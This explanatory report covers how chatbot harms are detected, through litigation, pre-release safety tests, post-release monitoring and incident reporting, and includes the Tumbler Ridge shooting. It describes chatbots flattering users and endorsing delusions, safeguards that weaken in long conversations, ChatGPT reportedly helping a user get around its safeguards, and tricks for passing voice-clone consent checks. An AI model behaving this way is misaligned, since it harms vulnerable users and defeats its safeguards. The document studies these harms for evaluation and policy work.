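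The companies have two other possible defences. Section 230, a 1996 US law, protects online services from liability for what other people post, but a chatbot writes its own replies. The First Amendment protects speech, but the judge in the Character.AI case was not prepared to say at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Meta and YouTube tried both defences after a California jury held them liable for harm to a child. In June 2026 the judge upheld the verdict because it rested on the platforms' design, not their content. Meta expects to win on appeal.

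Plaintiffs may also need an injury that the law recognises. In December 2025, a federal court in New York dismissed claims that the gambling company DraftKings had addicted its customers, because product liability in that state requires physical injury. Somebody who stopped seeing friends because of a chatbot could face the same obstacle. Courts are therefore likely to hear cases about deaths long before cases about ordinary emotional reliance, and they will rarely hear cases against nudification sites whose owners nobody can identify.

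### What discovery can reveal and settlements can hide

American lawsuits include a stage called discovery, in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Discovery could resolve disputes that interviews have left open. For example, dated Slack messages could show whether OpenAI's testers identified the sycophancy before the April 2025 update. The results of the A/B test could show how much the return rate mattered, and the memos from the Replika debate could show what staff had predicted in 2020.

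The woman whose former boyfriend allegedly stalked her could ask for the notes of the reviewer who restored his account. The notes might show that the reviewer read the threatening conversations and dismissed them, or that the review software never displayed them. These failures would need different remedies.

The public may still see very little. Judges commonly let companies keep business records and users' chats confidential during discovery, and many documents become public only if a lawyer uses them in open court. Companies can also resist subpoenas. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas about the Hugging Face attack with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state.

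A confidential settlement can end the process before any of this comes out, as happened with Character.AI. The families had good reasons to settle, since a trial would have meant years of waiting and a public argument about their children's mental health, but researchers and other parents lose the evidence. Settlements with states can be more open. For example, when Meta settled with nearly every state for $18 billion in August 2026, the safety measures it promised were public.

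Trials of the chatbot cases would add to the public record, but the families may have to wait a long time for them. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (1 December 2026) described the families in San Francisco as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

### Why OpenAI's own monitoring was not first

OpenAI had users' conversations on its own servers, so it could in principle have found delusional spirals before any reporter or relative did. But in early 2025 its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, which the law required them to look for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, and did not see how widespread disturbing conversations were.

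All three searches were designed on the assumption that the user is the wrongdoer, as were most pre-release tests. Companies also had a legitimate reason not to look for users in distress, since many people would object to having their chats searched for signs of mental illness.

The restored account may show what this kind of monitoring finds. According to the complaint, the system flagged a delusional man because something he wrote resembled an interest in weapons. If so, the reviewer was probably checking whether he was building a weapon, and may have been right that he wasn't. That check would not have covered his stalking of the woman.

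Other users say they warned OpenAI directly. According to Tech Observer (2026), Paul Hebert, who founded a group for people recovering from dependence on AI, sued the company in May 2026, alleging that it ignored four notifications about suicide that he sent in 2025. If his allegation is true, OpenAI had the information but lacked a working way to act on it.

OpenAI recognized the problem gradually. The emails, the study with MIT, the flattering update and users' posts were all signs of it. In June 2025, Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, told colleagues what his team was doing for vulnerable users. Some employees then approached him about relatives or friends who had had similar experiences. By the autumn, the company was searching conversations for discussion of suicide and self-harm.

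Altman wrote that serious problems affected "a very small percentage" of mentally fragile users. Mental health professionals told the Times that this may understate the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people could be prone to delusional thinking. That estimate counts people who might be vulnerable, whether or not a chatbot has harmed them, and they far outnumber the people who first emailed OpenAI's leaders.

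## Which tests before release could catch such harms?

Some users had already come to harm by the time OpenAI began searching chats for signs of distress. Tests before release could have warned of this earlier, but only if they covered more than the model's output.

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues sort safety tests into three layers. Capability tests examine what a model can produce, human interaction tests examine what happens when people use it, and systemic impact tests examine its effects on society, the economy and the environment. For a companion chatbot, a capability test might count affectionate replies. A human interaction test might check whether users see their friends less after a month, and a systemic impact test might look for rising loneliness in places where many people use these chatbots.

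*Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) covers every safety evaluation of generative AI that its researchers, all at Google DeepMind, knew of up to October 2023. Of these evaluations, 85.6% tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. Three-quarters dealt with text. The team found only four evaluations of audio and none of video, although the first reported voice-clone fraud had happened four years earlier. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), by many of the same researchers, concluded that most evaluations still centred on the model and neglected the setting in which people use it.

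### Test conversations written with clinicians

For its October 2025 tests, OpenAI first defined the types of harm it wanted to find and wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies. Outside specialists reviewed the definitions. More than 170 clinicians helped, for instance by writing ideal answers or rating the chatbot's. OpenAI then put together more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each subject, and a language model graded the chatbot's replies against the company's rules. Psychiatrists and psychologists separately compared more than 1,800 replies from new and older models.

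OpenAI also estimated how often poor replies occurred in live conversations.

| Subject | Automated test: August model | Automated test: October model | Clinicians' review: fewer poor replies than GPT-4o | Live traffic: fewer poor replies than the August model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 27% | 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% | About 80% |

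The automated scores improved more than the live results on two of the three subjects. In the test on delusions, psychosis and mania, the share of poor replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, compared with a drop of 65% in live traffic. For emotional reliance, the share fell by 94% in the test and about 80% in live traffic. OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to track its progress, so the model may have improved most on conversations that resembled the test. The comparison is inexact, though, because the test conversations were deliberately harder than ordinary ones.

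The clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, so some of the improvement may predate that model. In August, OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A score of 92% means only that 92% of replies followed OpenAI's rules. The clinicians disagreed with each other about a quarter of the time, so the score doesn't show how many of them would have approved of those replies.

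This kind of test would probably have caught the problem with delusions, since the August model failed it nearly three times in four when OpenAI ran it afterwards. It could also catch a chatbot that encourages a user who says he prefers it to real people. It is less likely to catch an attachment that the user never mentions, and it would not catch fake nudes or cloned voices.

### Long conversations

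OpenAI has said that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. In its example, ChatGPT gives a suicidal user a crisis line at first, but after many messages offers an answer that breaks the company's rules. OpenAI responded by testing its models on long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail them, and estimated that its latest models remained reliable more than 95% of the time. Its most detailed published results cover users who ask for instructions for suicide or self-harm. A chatbot could do well on those tests by refusing, even if it would encourage a user's delusion.

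*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested for delusions more directly by replaying parts of real chats from 18 people who had reported psychological harm. The researchers gave a new model the conversation up to one of the user's messages and let it write the next reply. A judge model then checked the reply for one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion. The researchers discarded the reply and repeated the process at the user's next message in the original conversation.

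In a test that replayed existing chats with different models, GPT-4o showed delusional behaviours, such as endorsing the user's false belief, in 50.3% of its replies. The rate was 32.3% for the older GPT-4 Turbo and 15.6% for the much newer GPT-5.4. A similar test in 2024 might therefore have shown OpenAI that GPT-4o was worse than GPT-4 Turbo in this respect. However, most of the replayed chats had originally been with GPT-4o, which may have made that model more likely to continue in the same way.

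Longer chat histories made some behaviours worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage a suicidal user from self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. In a separate analysis, each extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviours by about four percentage points, even after accounting for the chatbot's earlier behaviour in the chat.

A replay can't show where the new model would have taken the conversation. GPT-5.4 might have talked the user out of the idea at the second message or led him to a different idea.

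Some warning signs are spread across several chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time so that ChatGPT can use them in later chats. In tests spanning several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe replies improved by 52% when users might harm others and by 39% when they might harm themselves.

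OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so outsiders can't tell how many unsafe replies remained. A 52% improvement could mean that safe replies rose from 40% to 61% or from 60% to 91%. The summaries also cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. They would not help with a user who grows more convinced of a cosmic discovery over ten chats or gradually stops seeing friends. Developers could test for both in the same way.

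### Simulated users who play a vulnerable person

A simulated user can react to what the chatbot writes, unlike a person in a replayed chat. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) created 30 such users by combining five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or insecure attachment, with six aims, such as having a belief confirmed. Three psychiatrists developed the profiles. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play each user and told it to stay in character while trying to draw out a harmful reply, without directly asking for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime.

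Claude then talked to each of nine chatbot models for up to ten exchanges, and other AI judges scored the replies. With three repeats, there were 810 conversations. Replies were most concerning when the simulated user was prone to psychosis or mania, and they became more concerning as the conversations continued. Simulated users with the same aims but no vulnerability received safer replies, so leading questions alone do not explain the results.

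*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots using 30 characters based on 40 real case reports. Each character went through two versions of a 16-turn conversation. In both, the character became steadily more distressed and finally disclosed thoughts of self-harm or of harming others. In one version, the character also had a delusion. The chatbots recognised distress about equally often in both versions, but some were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the character towards help when the character had a delusion.

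When the user was deluded, fewer than 5% of replies from GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 supported the delusion. The figure was 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller open-weight models. All six stayed below 6% in the version without a delusion, so a developer who tested only for ordinary distress could have approved any of them. Telling the models to assess the user's distress before replying did not solve the problem. They needed to check for delusions and have explicit guidance on how to respond. The weakest models were unreliable at spotting delusions.

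It is less clear how closely simulated users resemble real ones. Weilnhammer and colleagues had 27 clinicians check a sample of exchanges, and the clinicians rated 80% as broadly plausible or genuine and 1% as clearly artificial. But each exchange can look believable even if the set as a whole differs from what real people write.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real conversations with simulated ones on the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while six simulators based on general-purpose models averaged between 309 and 2,102. Simulated users also tended to give more praise and more personal information. The researchers warn that these differences could make chatbots look better than they are.

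Those conversations were about specific tasks, so the findings may not apply to people in crisis. If they do, a real person might reveal less about a growing delusion than a simulated one, making the delusion harder for a chatbot to recognise. But a simulated user told to provoke failures pushes harder than most people would, so these tests could underestimate or overestimate the risk. *SimAI* (2026) reports that 42 simulated vulnerable users exposed the same kinds of failure as psychologists who had played such users. Its researchers have not yet compared the results with real users' conversations.

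Tests with simulated users could have caught chatbots that support delusions or encourage dependence. These tests can show how a chatbot treats a lonely user, but not whether a real person becomes lonelier after using it.

### Trials with volunteers

In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue that a grader can label a reply as friendly without knowing whether it makes anyone dependent. Researchers have to measure the effect on people, but experiments are too expensive to run for every possible harm. They suggest using an experiment to establish which behaviours affect people, then testing later models for those behaviours automatically.

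In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, four weeks of using a warm chatbot increased people's wish for AI companionship. A developer could build on this result by scoring each new model for the same kind of warmth before launch, without running a four-week trial each time.

An opt-in trial release is simpler, because the developer only has to let volunteers use a new model early and ask what they notice. Volunteers might have complained about the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update as quickly as the public did. However, they are likely to be enthusiasts, and some would have enjoyed the praise.

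The developer would learn more by randomly giving half the volunteers the new version and half the old one for a month. It could ask both groups about their sleep, spending and friendships as well as their opinion of the chatbot. That could reveal flattery and growing attachment, but an ordinary trial would be far too small to detect psychotic episodes that affect a few users in a million. It would also miss harm to people outside the trial, such as a woman whose photograph a volunteer had uploaded.

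### People who never use the product

An impact assessment can include people other than a product's users, such as those whom a user photographs or telephones. The developer works out whom the product could affect, asks those people how it might hurt them, and turns their answers into tests. The developer should also decide in advance which results would delay the launch. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, warn that evaluations designed without affected communities can reflect researchers' assumptions instead of people's experience.

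A team that thought of the harm from Grok's picture editing only as nudity might have built a filter that still allowed transparent bikinis and other degrading edits. Women who had been targeted before could have told the team that a picture can humiliate someone without showing her naked.

The developer then needs to test the whole product, with its filters, accounts and sharing features. For an image editor, testers could upload AI-generated photographs of clothed adults and ask for sexual or degrading edits in plain words, slang and several languages. The photographs should show people with different skin colours, because some face-swap filters failed only on a dark-skinned person. Testers should also check where the edited image appears and who can see it.

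Testers of a voice-cloning product could try to get past its consent check by uploading a clip from a stranger's public video, reading the wrong script aloud, playing a recording of the right one or trying to skip the step. The law students who examined Speechify reported that two of these tricks worked. A strict check can exclude people with a good reason to clone a voice, such as someone who has lost their own to illness and has only old recordings, so the developer should test whether these people have another way to prove consent.

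These tests would have caught Grok's undressing edits and the weak consent checks in voice-cloning products. A consent check can't stop a scammer who uses a ready-made voice or hires a human mimic, though. The tests would have been less useful for Stable Diffusion, because people could remove its safeguards. Weidinger and colleagues suggest using comparable technologies to forecast effects that developers can't measure before release. Developers could have used DeepNude this way for Stable Diffusion.

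### Tests written after the harm

OpenAI wrote its test for delusions after users had become delusional, and Moore and colleagues needed transcripts from people who had already been harmed. Such tests may do little to reveal new kinds of harm, but they can stop known ones from returning, which is useful because a newer model can be worse than an older one. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws a similar lesson from fields such as aerospace and pharmaceuticals, where safety measures have to reflect real-world performance and be refined repeatedly.

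Tests with simulated users depend less on past incidents. Weilnhammer and colleagues based their user profiles on established accounts of mental illness, so psychologists could have role-played similar users before ChatGPT existed. The profiles include people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who keep seeking reassurance, a problem outside the three topics of OpenAI's October tests.

Even so, testers have to choose which people to simulate, and none of the 30 profiles would have fitted Eugene Torres, the accountant with no history of mental illness. Volunteers who can report anything that troubles them are more likely to reveal an unanticipated harm, if it is common enough to occur among them.

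### Developers who grade themselves

OpenAI wrote the rules, chose the conversations, trained the model and published the scores. It uses the clinician-informed tests internally, so outsiders can't simply rerun them.

Developers' reports also tend to leave out details that outsiders need. Reuel and colleagues scored 186 release reports from 0 to 3 for how fully they described tests of social impacts such as bias, privacy and energy use. The reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. The comparison favours outsiders, because a developer scores zero for each subject it omits, while an outside researcher normally publishes only on subjects they have tested. The scores also measure disclosure, not the quality of the tests. But one developer told the researchers that such evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business results or are required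 by regulation.

Independent tests support OpenAI's claim that its newer models handle vulnerable users better. Moore and colleagues found far fewer delusional behaviours in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-4o, and Weilnhammer and colleagues found that newer models were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Neither team compared the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5, so their results don't confirm the rise from 27% to 92% that OpenAI reported.

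The independent tests also found remaining problems. In tests by Moore and colleagues, GPT-5.4 discouraged users from harming themselves or others in only 63.2% of its replies. Larger models were not always safer. Claude Opus 4.7 showed behaviours such as romantic affection in 27.0% of replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Outsiders rely on AI judges too. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, the judge's scores correlated with clinicians' ratings at 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.41 correlation among the clinicians' own ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best, at 1.02 on a scale from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful), but Claude models had played the user and judged the replies. With GPT-5 in both roles, the score worsened to 1.9. The choice of examiner can therefore affect the result, although 1.9 was still better than the 3.02 the Claude judge had given the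 next-best model.

Outside research can also have commercial ties. Microsoft AI, which makes the Copilot chatbot, paid for the clinicians' ratings in that study and employs one of the study's lead researchers. The study tested nine chatbots, but not Copilot.

The researchers also tested the models through public APIs, which lack the memory and extra safeguards of the consumer apps. Outside testers could catch a harm before release only if they had early access to the finished product and the developer was willing to delay the launch over a serious problem.

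## What can monitoring after release detect, and what stays hidden?

Monitoring after release covers real users, whereas most tests before release rely on simulated users or volunteers. But no single party sees the whole of a harm. The company has a record of the conversation, a hospital or bank sees the consequences, and journalists hear about a few cases in which somebody has connected the two.

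### Analysing conversations in bulk

A company that stores users' chats can have software classify them and report only the totals. Anthropic does this with a tool called Clio. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, the software groups similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group without quoting anyone. Researchers read the summaries instead of the chats.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used this method on 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment, which can take three forms. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could wrongly convince her that the land is scrub, pressure her into values that aren't really hers, or write a public comment for her that doesn't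 reflect her opinion.

The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so they mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. A small model first discarded chats with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. It also checked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written and they had sent.

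| What could be distorted | What counted as severe | Chats with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.018% |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance because of an acute crisis. At Claude's rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

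The risk varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of use, which lowered the overall average.

In conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, the chatbot usually flattered the user rather than inventing facts. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling, and most of these conversations escalated. Users typically asked for validation, received it and built on it, much like the simulated user in Chandra and colleagues' model.

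These rates are approximate because a Claude model was judging Claude's conversations. More than 95% of its ratings came within one level of a human's, but that includes any moderate cases it rated as severe. Severe cases are so rare that a few such mistakes could change the rate considerably. The first screening step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

News coverage can easily drop the word "potential" from a study's findings. Tangermann wrote in *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens* that one conversation in 1,300 "led to" reality distortion, although he noted further down that the study had not measured confirmed harm.

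### Whether the problem grew during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary chats for a limited time, so the researchers studied changes over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June, but stayed below 10%.

Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharp rise, but the share climbed over several months instead of jumping when the models came out, so the release can't be the whole explanation. People also talked more about risky subjects as the year went on, but the share rose within those subjects too. Users may also have had fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about as the models improved, which would make emotional conversations a larger proportion of the rated ones. Sharma and colleagues could not tell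 how much each factor contributed.

Conversations with potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which a user had apparently adopted a false belief. Most of these users gave no sign of regret. A company that relied on complaints would therefore rarely hear from some of the people it most needed to find.

The study rated each conversation separately, so it could not show whether a person came back the next day in a worse state. It also left out conversations in which the user had malicious intent, such as a scammer asking for a script. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis on Claude's private chats, but Anthropic published its prompts, and other companies could use them on their own chats.

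### Following the same people for months

A cohort study follows the same users for months through questionnaires and, with their permission, medical records. Researchers could learn that a user had stopped working or gone to hospital, even if the user never mentioned it to the chatbot.

Dropouts seriously weaken studies that follow users over time, such as the year-long study of Character.AI users, because the people who leave may be the ones who became most unwell. Medical records can help, since they show hospital admissions even for patients who have stopped answering questionnaires. But they may not show that someone has stopped seeing friends, because that person may never go to a doctor about it.

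Models also change faster than such studies can finish. Someone who joined a year-long study of ChatGPT in March 2025 would have started with GPT-4o, received the flattering update before it was withdrawn, and been moved to GPT-5 in August. OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following February. If the participant became more isolated during the year, an average over all those versions would not show which one contributed.

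Researchers can partly solve this by recording which model version produced each reply. The company could also help by giving each update to a random half of the cohort first.

Randomised trials are quicker but usually narrower. Sharma and colleagues cite one by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), who found that people readily followed an AI's personal advice but the advice did not improve their wellbeing. Transcripts alone would have shown the advice and perhaps users thanking the AI for it, but not whether their wellbeing improved.

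### How a news story becomes an incident

Incident databases collect cases from many companies, so they can reveal patterns that no single developer would see. Members of the public submit articles and other reports to the AI Incident Database. Its editors decide whether each describes a new incident or one already in the database, so ten articles about the same lawsuit should produce one entry.

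The OECD's monitor automates much of this work by using AI to process news coverage. In the entry *AI Voice Cloning Scams Cause Major Financial Losses in the US*, for example, AI generated both the summary and the explanation of why the events count as an incident. The OECD warns readers not to report such information as its official view.

That entry covers hundreds of millions of dollars in losses among a very large number of victims. A count of incidents could give it the same weight as one embarrassing chatbot reply, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how much harm AI is causing.

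The count also rises when journalists become more interested. Suppose that 1,000 people are harmed in each of two years, and newspapers report five cases in the first year and 50 in the second. The database would show a tenfold increase. Such a jump is likely after a famous lawsuit, because reporters look for similar cases and relatives know whom to call.

Incident databases are useful for finding out whether a harm has ever happened, but they can't show how often it happens. A tester who reads the entries on chatbots and suicide could turn several of them into test conversations in an afternoon. The databases seldom include harms too ordinary to make the news, such as a teenager gradually ceasing to see friends.

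### Duties to report serious incidents

Mandatory reporting could reveal cases that never reach a newspaper. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The act defines these as events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to outcomes such as a death, serious harm to someone's health, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

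This can cover psychological harm. The EU's code of practice for these providers includes mental health in its definition of harm to health. It sets a deadline of 10 days for a first report about a death and 15 days for one about serious harm to health. Neither text lists fraud separately. A large theft might count as serious harm to property, but many voice-cloning companies don't provide a model powerful enough for the duty to apply.

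The act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices. Ordinary companion chatbots and picture editors generally aren't classed as high-risk.

In both cases, someone has to connect the AI to the harm before anyone can report it. A developer may never hear that a user went to hospital. If it does, it may argue that the person would have become ill anyway. It may also hesitate to report the case because a report could later help a family that sues.

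California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is aimed at catastrophes. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, including harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. One user's suicide or one family's stolen savings would not normally qualify. The annual reports required by SB 243, the state's companion chatbot law, are more relevant to such cases, but they cover referrals to crisis services and not what happened to the users.

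### Sharing the borderline cases

Moore and colleagues, the Stanford-led team that studied 19 people's chat logs, want companies to share anonymised records of harmful events with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure repositories. They also want companies to publish the results of their safety experiments in peer-reviewed venues, whatever the outcome.

The most useful part of the proposal concerns borderline events, in which the pattern of use looked worrying but no harm followed. These would provide the comparison group that the team's study lacked. If a repository held 100 long conversations about cosmic discoveries and only five ended in a crisis, researchers could look for how those five differed from the rest.

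Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects without waiting for proof that the medicine caused them. A similar system for chatbots would need a way to learn about outcomes, since a company can only label a case harmless if it knows what happened to the user. Anonymising the records would also be difficult, because a colleague might still recognise someone from a 400-page conversation about their marriage, illness and job after the name is removed.

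OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the EU's code of practice, which commits them to reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. Meta declined to sign in 2025. The reports don't go to independent researchers, and they don't cover borderline incidents. OpenAI has worked with MIT on ChatGPT data, and Anthropic wrote its study with outside academics, but in both cases the company chose the project.

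Moore and colleagues advise caution about any percentage that depends on a language model to classify chats, and recommend having people check samples by hand. This applies to their own estimates as well as those from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Models that leave no logs

Nobody keeps a central record of how many people run downloaded models at home, what they ask for or whether an update made a model worse. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as download counts, visits to nudification sites and reports from victims.

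New laws may not change that. Canada's Bill C-34 would regulate chatbots, but Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* explains that a "chatbot service" under the bill must communicate over the internet and be publicly available through a website or app. A model running offline on a user's computer seems to fall outside that definition.

What monitoring can detect therefore varies from harm to harm.

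| | Fake nudes | Voice-clone scams | Emotional reliance | Delusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Requests, if the company runs the model | The script, but not the call | What the user says about it | The chatbot's replies, but not the illness |
| Cohort studies | Only victims who know | Only victims who suspect a clone | Well suited | Need many people or medical records |
| Incident databases | Cases in the news | Cases in the news | Rarely | Mostly deaths, crimes and lawsuits |
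| EU incident reports | Possibly, as a breach of rights | Possibly, as harm to property | Only if someone's health suffers badly | If the provider learns of serious harm |

A survey of a product's users would miss a woman depicted in a fake nude or a man whose voice a scammer has copied, unless they also used the product.

### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and some might stop asking for help if they knew a company was searching their chats for signs of illness. A list of users flagged as possibly suicidal or delusional would also be valuable to a blackmailer and damaging if it leaked.

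Analysing chats in aggregate partly answers the privacy objection to monitoring. A company can use totals to learn that a new model flatters people more than the old one, without knowing who the users are, and it can delete the labels on individual chats once it has counted them. Software still has to read the private messages, and users have to trust the company not to use that software for something else.

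Aggregate analysis also can't help the person in the conversation. If a company learns that one chat in 300 involves a severely vulnerable user, it has to decide whether to find out who those users are.

A provider that detects a user in crisis could respond without involving the police. Moore and colleagues found that many of their participants had repeated crises while messaging a chatbot, and they doubt that providing a helpline number is enough. They suggest that trained crisis responders could review flagged chats and join the conversation. Users would then at least know that someone was reading their messages.

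Warning other people is a more serious step. Therapists have long had to decide when to do it. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who has reason to believe that a patient is dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask follow-up questions, while a company's reviewer has only some text, possibly fiction, from a stranger among hundreds of millions of users.

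### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. OpenAI banned the account but told nobody outside the company.

On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old who had used the account killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The victims were the shooter's mother and half-brother, five students and an educator, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026). The shooter then died by suicide. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

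In this case, monitoring software found the account and people read the messages. But they then applied a rule that required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports. OpenAI defended a high threshold by saying that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that referrals raise privacy concerns.

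Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister. She said the company had already loosened its criteria for referring accounts, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. She said it would have referred the shooter's first account under the new criteria. She also disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public.

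Sam Altman later apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW. In September, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had discussed the effects of a classroom shooting and helped the user get around its safeguards, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*. If that is right, the ban did little, and ChatGPT's replies were a failure regardless of the rule on calling the police.

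The province sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, alleging that the company should have warned the police. No court has ruled on that claim. A warning might not have prevented the attack, since police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns. Judging the June decision fairly would require knowing how many similar accounts the reviewers saw and how many of those users later hurt someone.

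Requiring companies to report every disturbing chat to the police would be worse than setting a high threshold for reporting. Most alarms about rare events are false, so police could end up visiting thousands of novelists, frightened teenagers and people with intrusive thoughts. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, argues that blanket reporting would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police, but he also objects to a threshold that nobody outside the company can examine. An independent reviewer could address this by regularly reading a sample of the cases a company decided not to refer, with names removed.

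Bill C-34 would leave much of the decision open. It would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful replies and to have crisis procedures for self-harm, suicide and violence (CityNews, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). As introduced, it did not require them to report violent content to the police. The minister responsible told British Columbia's attorney general that he wanted guidelines instead (Winnipeg Free Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). Emily Laidlaw, a law professor, told The Logic that if the government sets a threshold, it will have to define it very narrowly.

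The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* makes the opposite complaint to the province's. The campaign group fears that vague duties, backed by penalties of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, would push companies to watch more chats and hand more of them to the police. A company has a clear reason to over-report if it can be fined for missing a killer but not for sending police to an innocent user. In early December, while the House of Commons heritage committee was still hearing witnesses, Geist (2026) criticised the bill in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* for leaving so many issues to later regulations.
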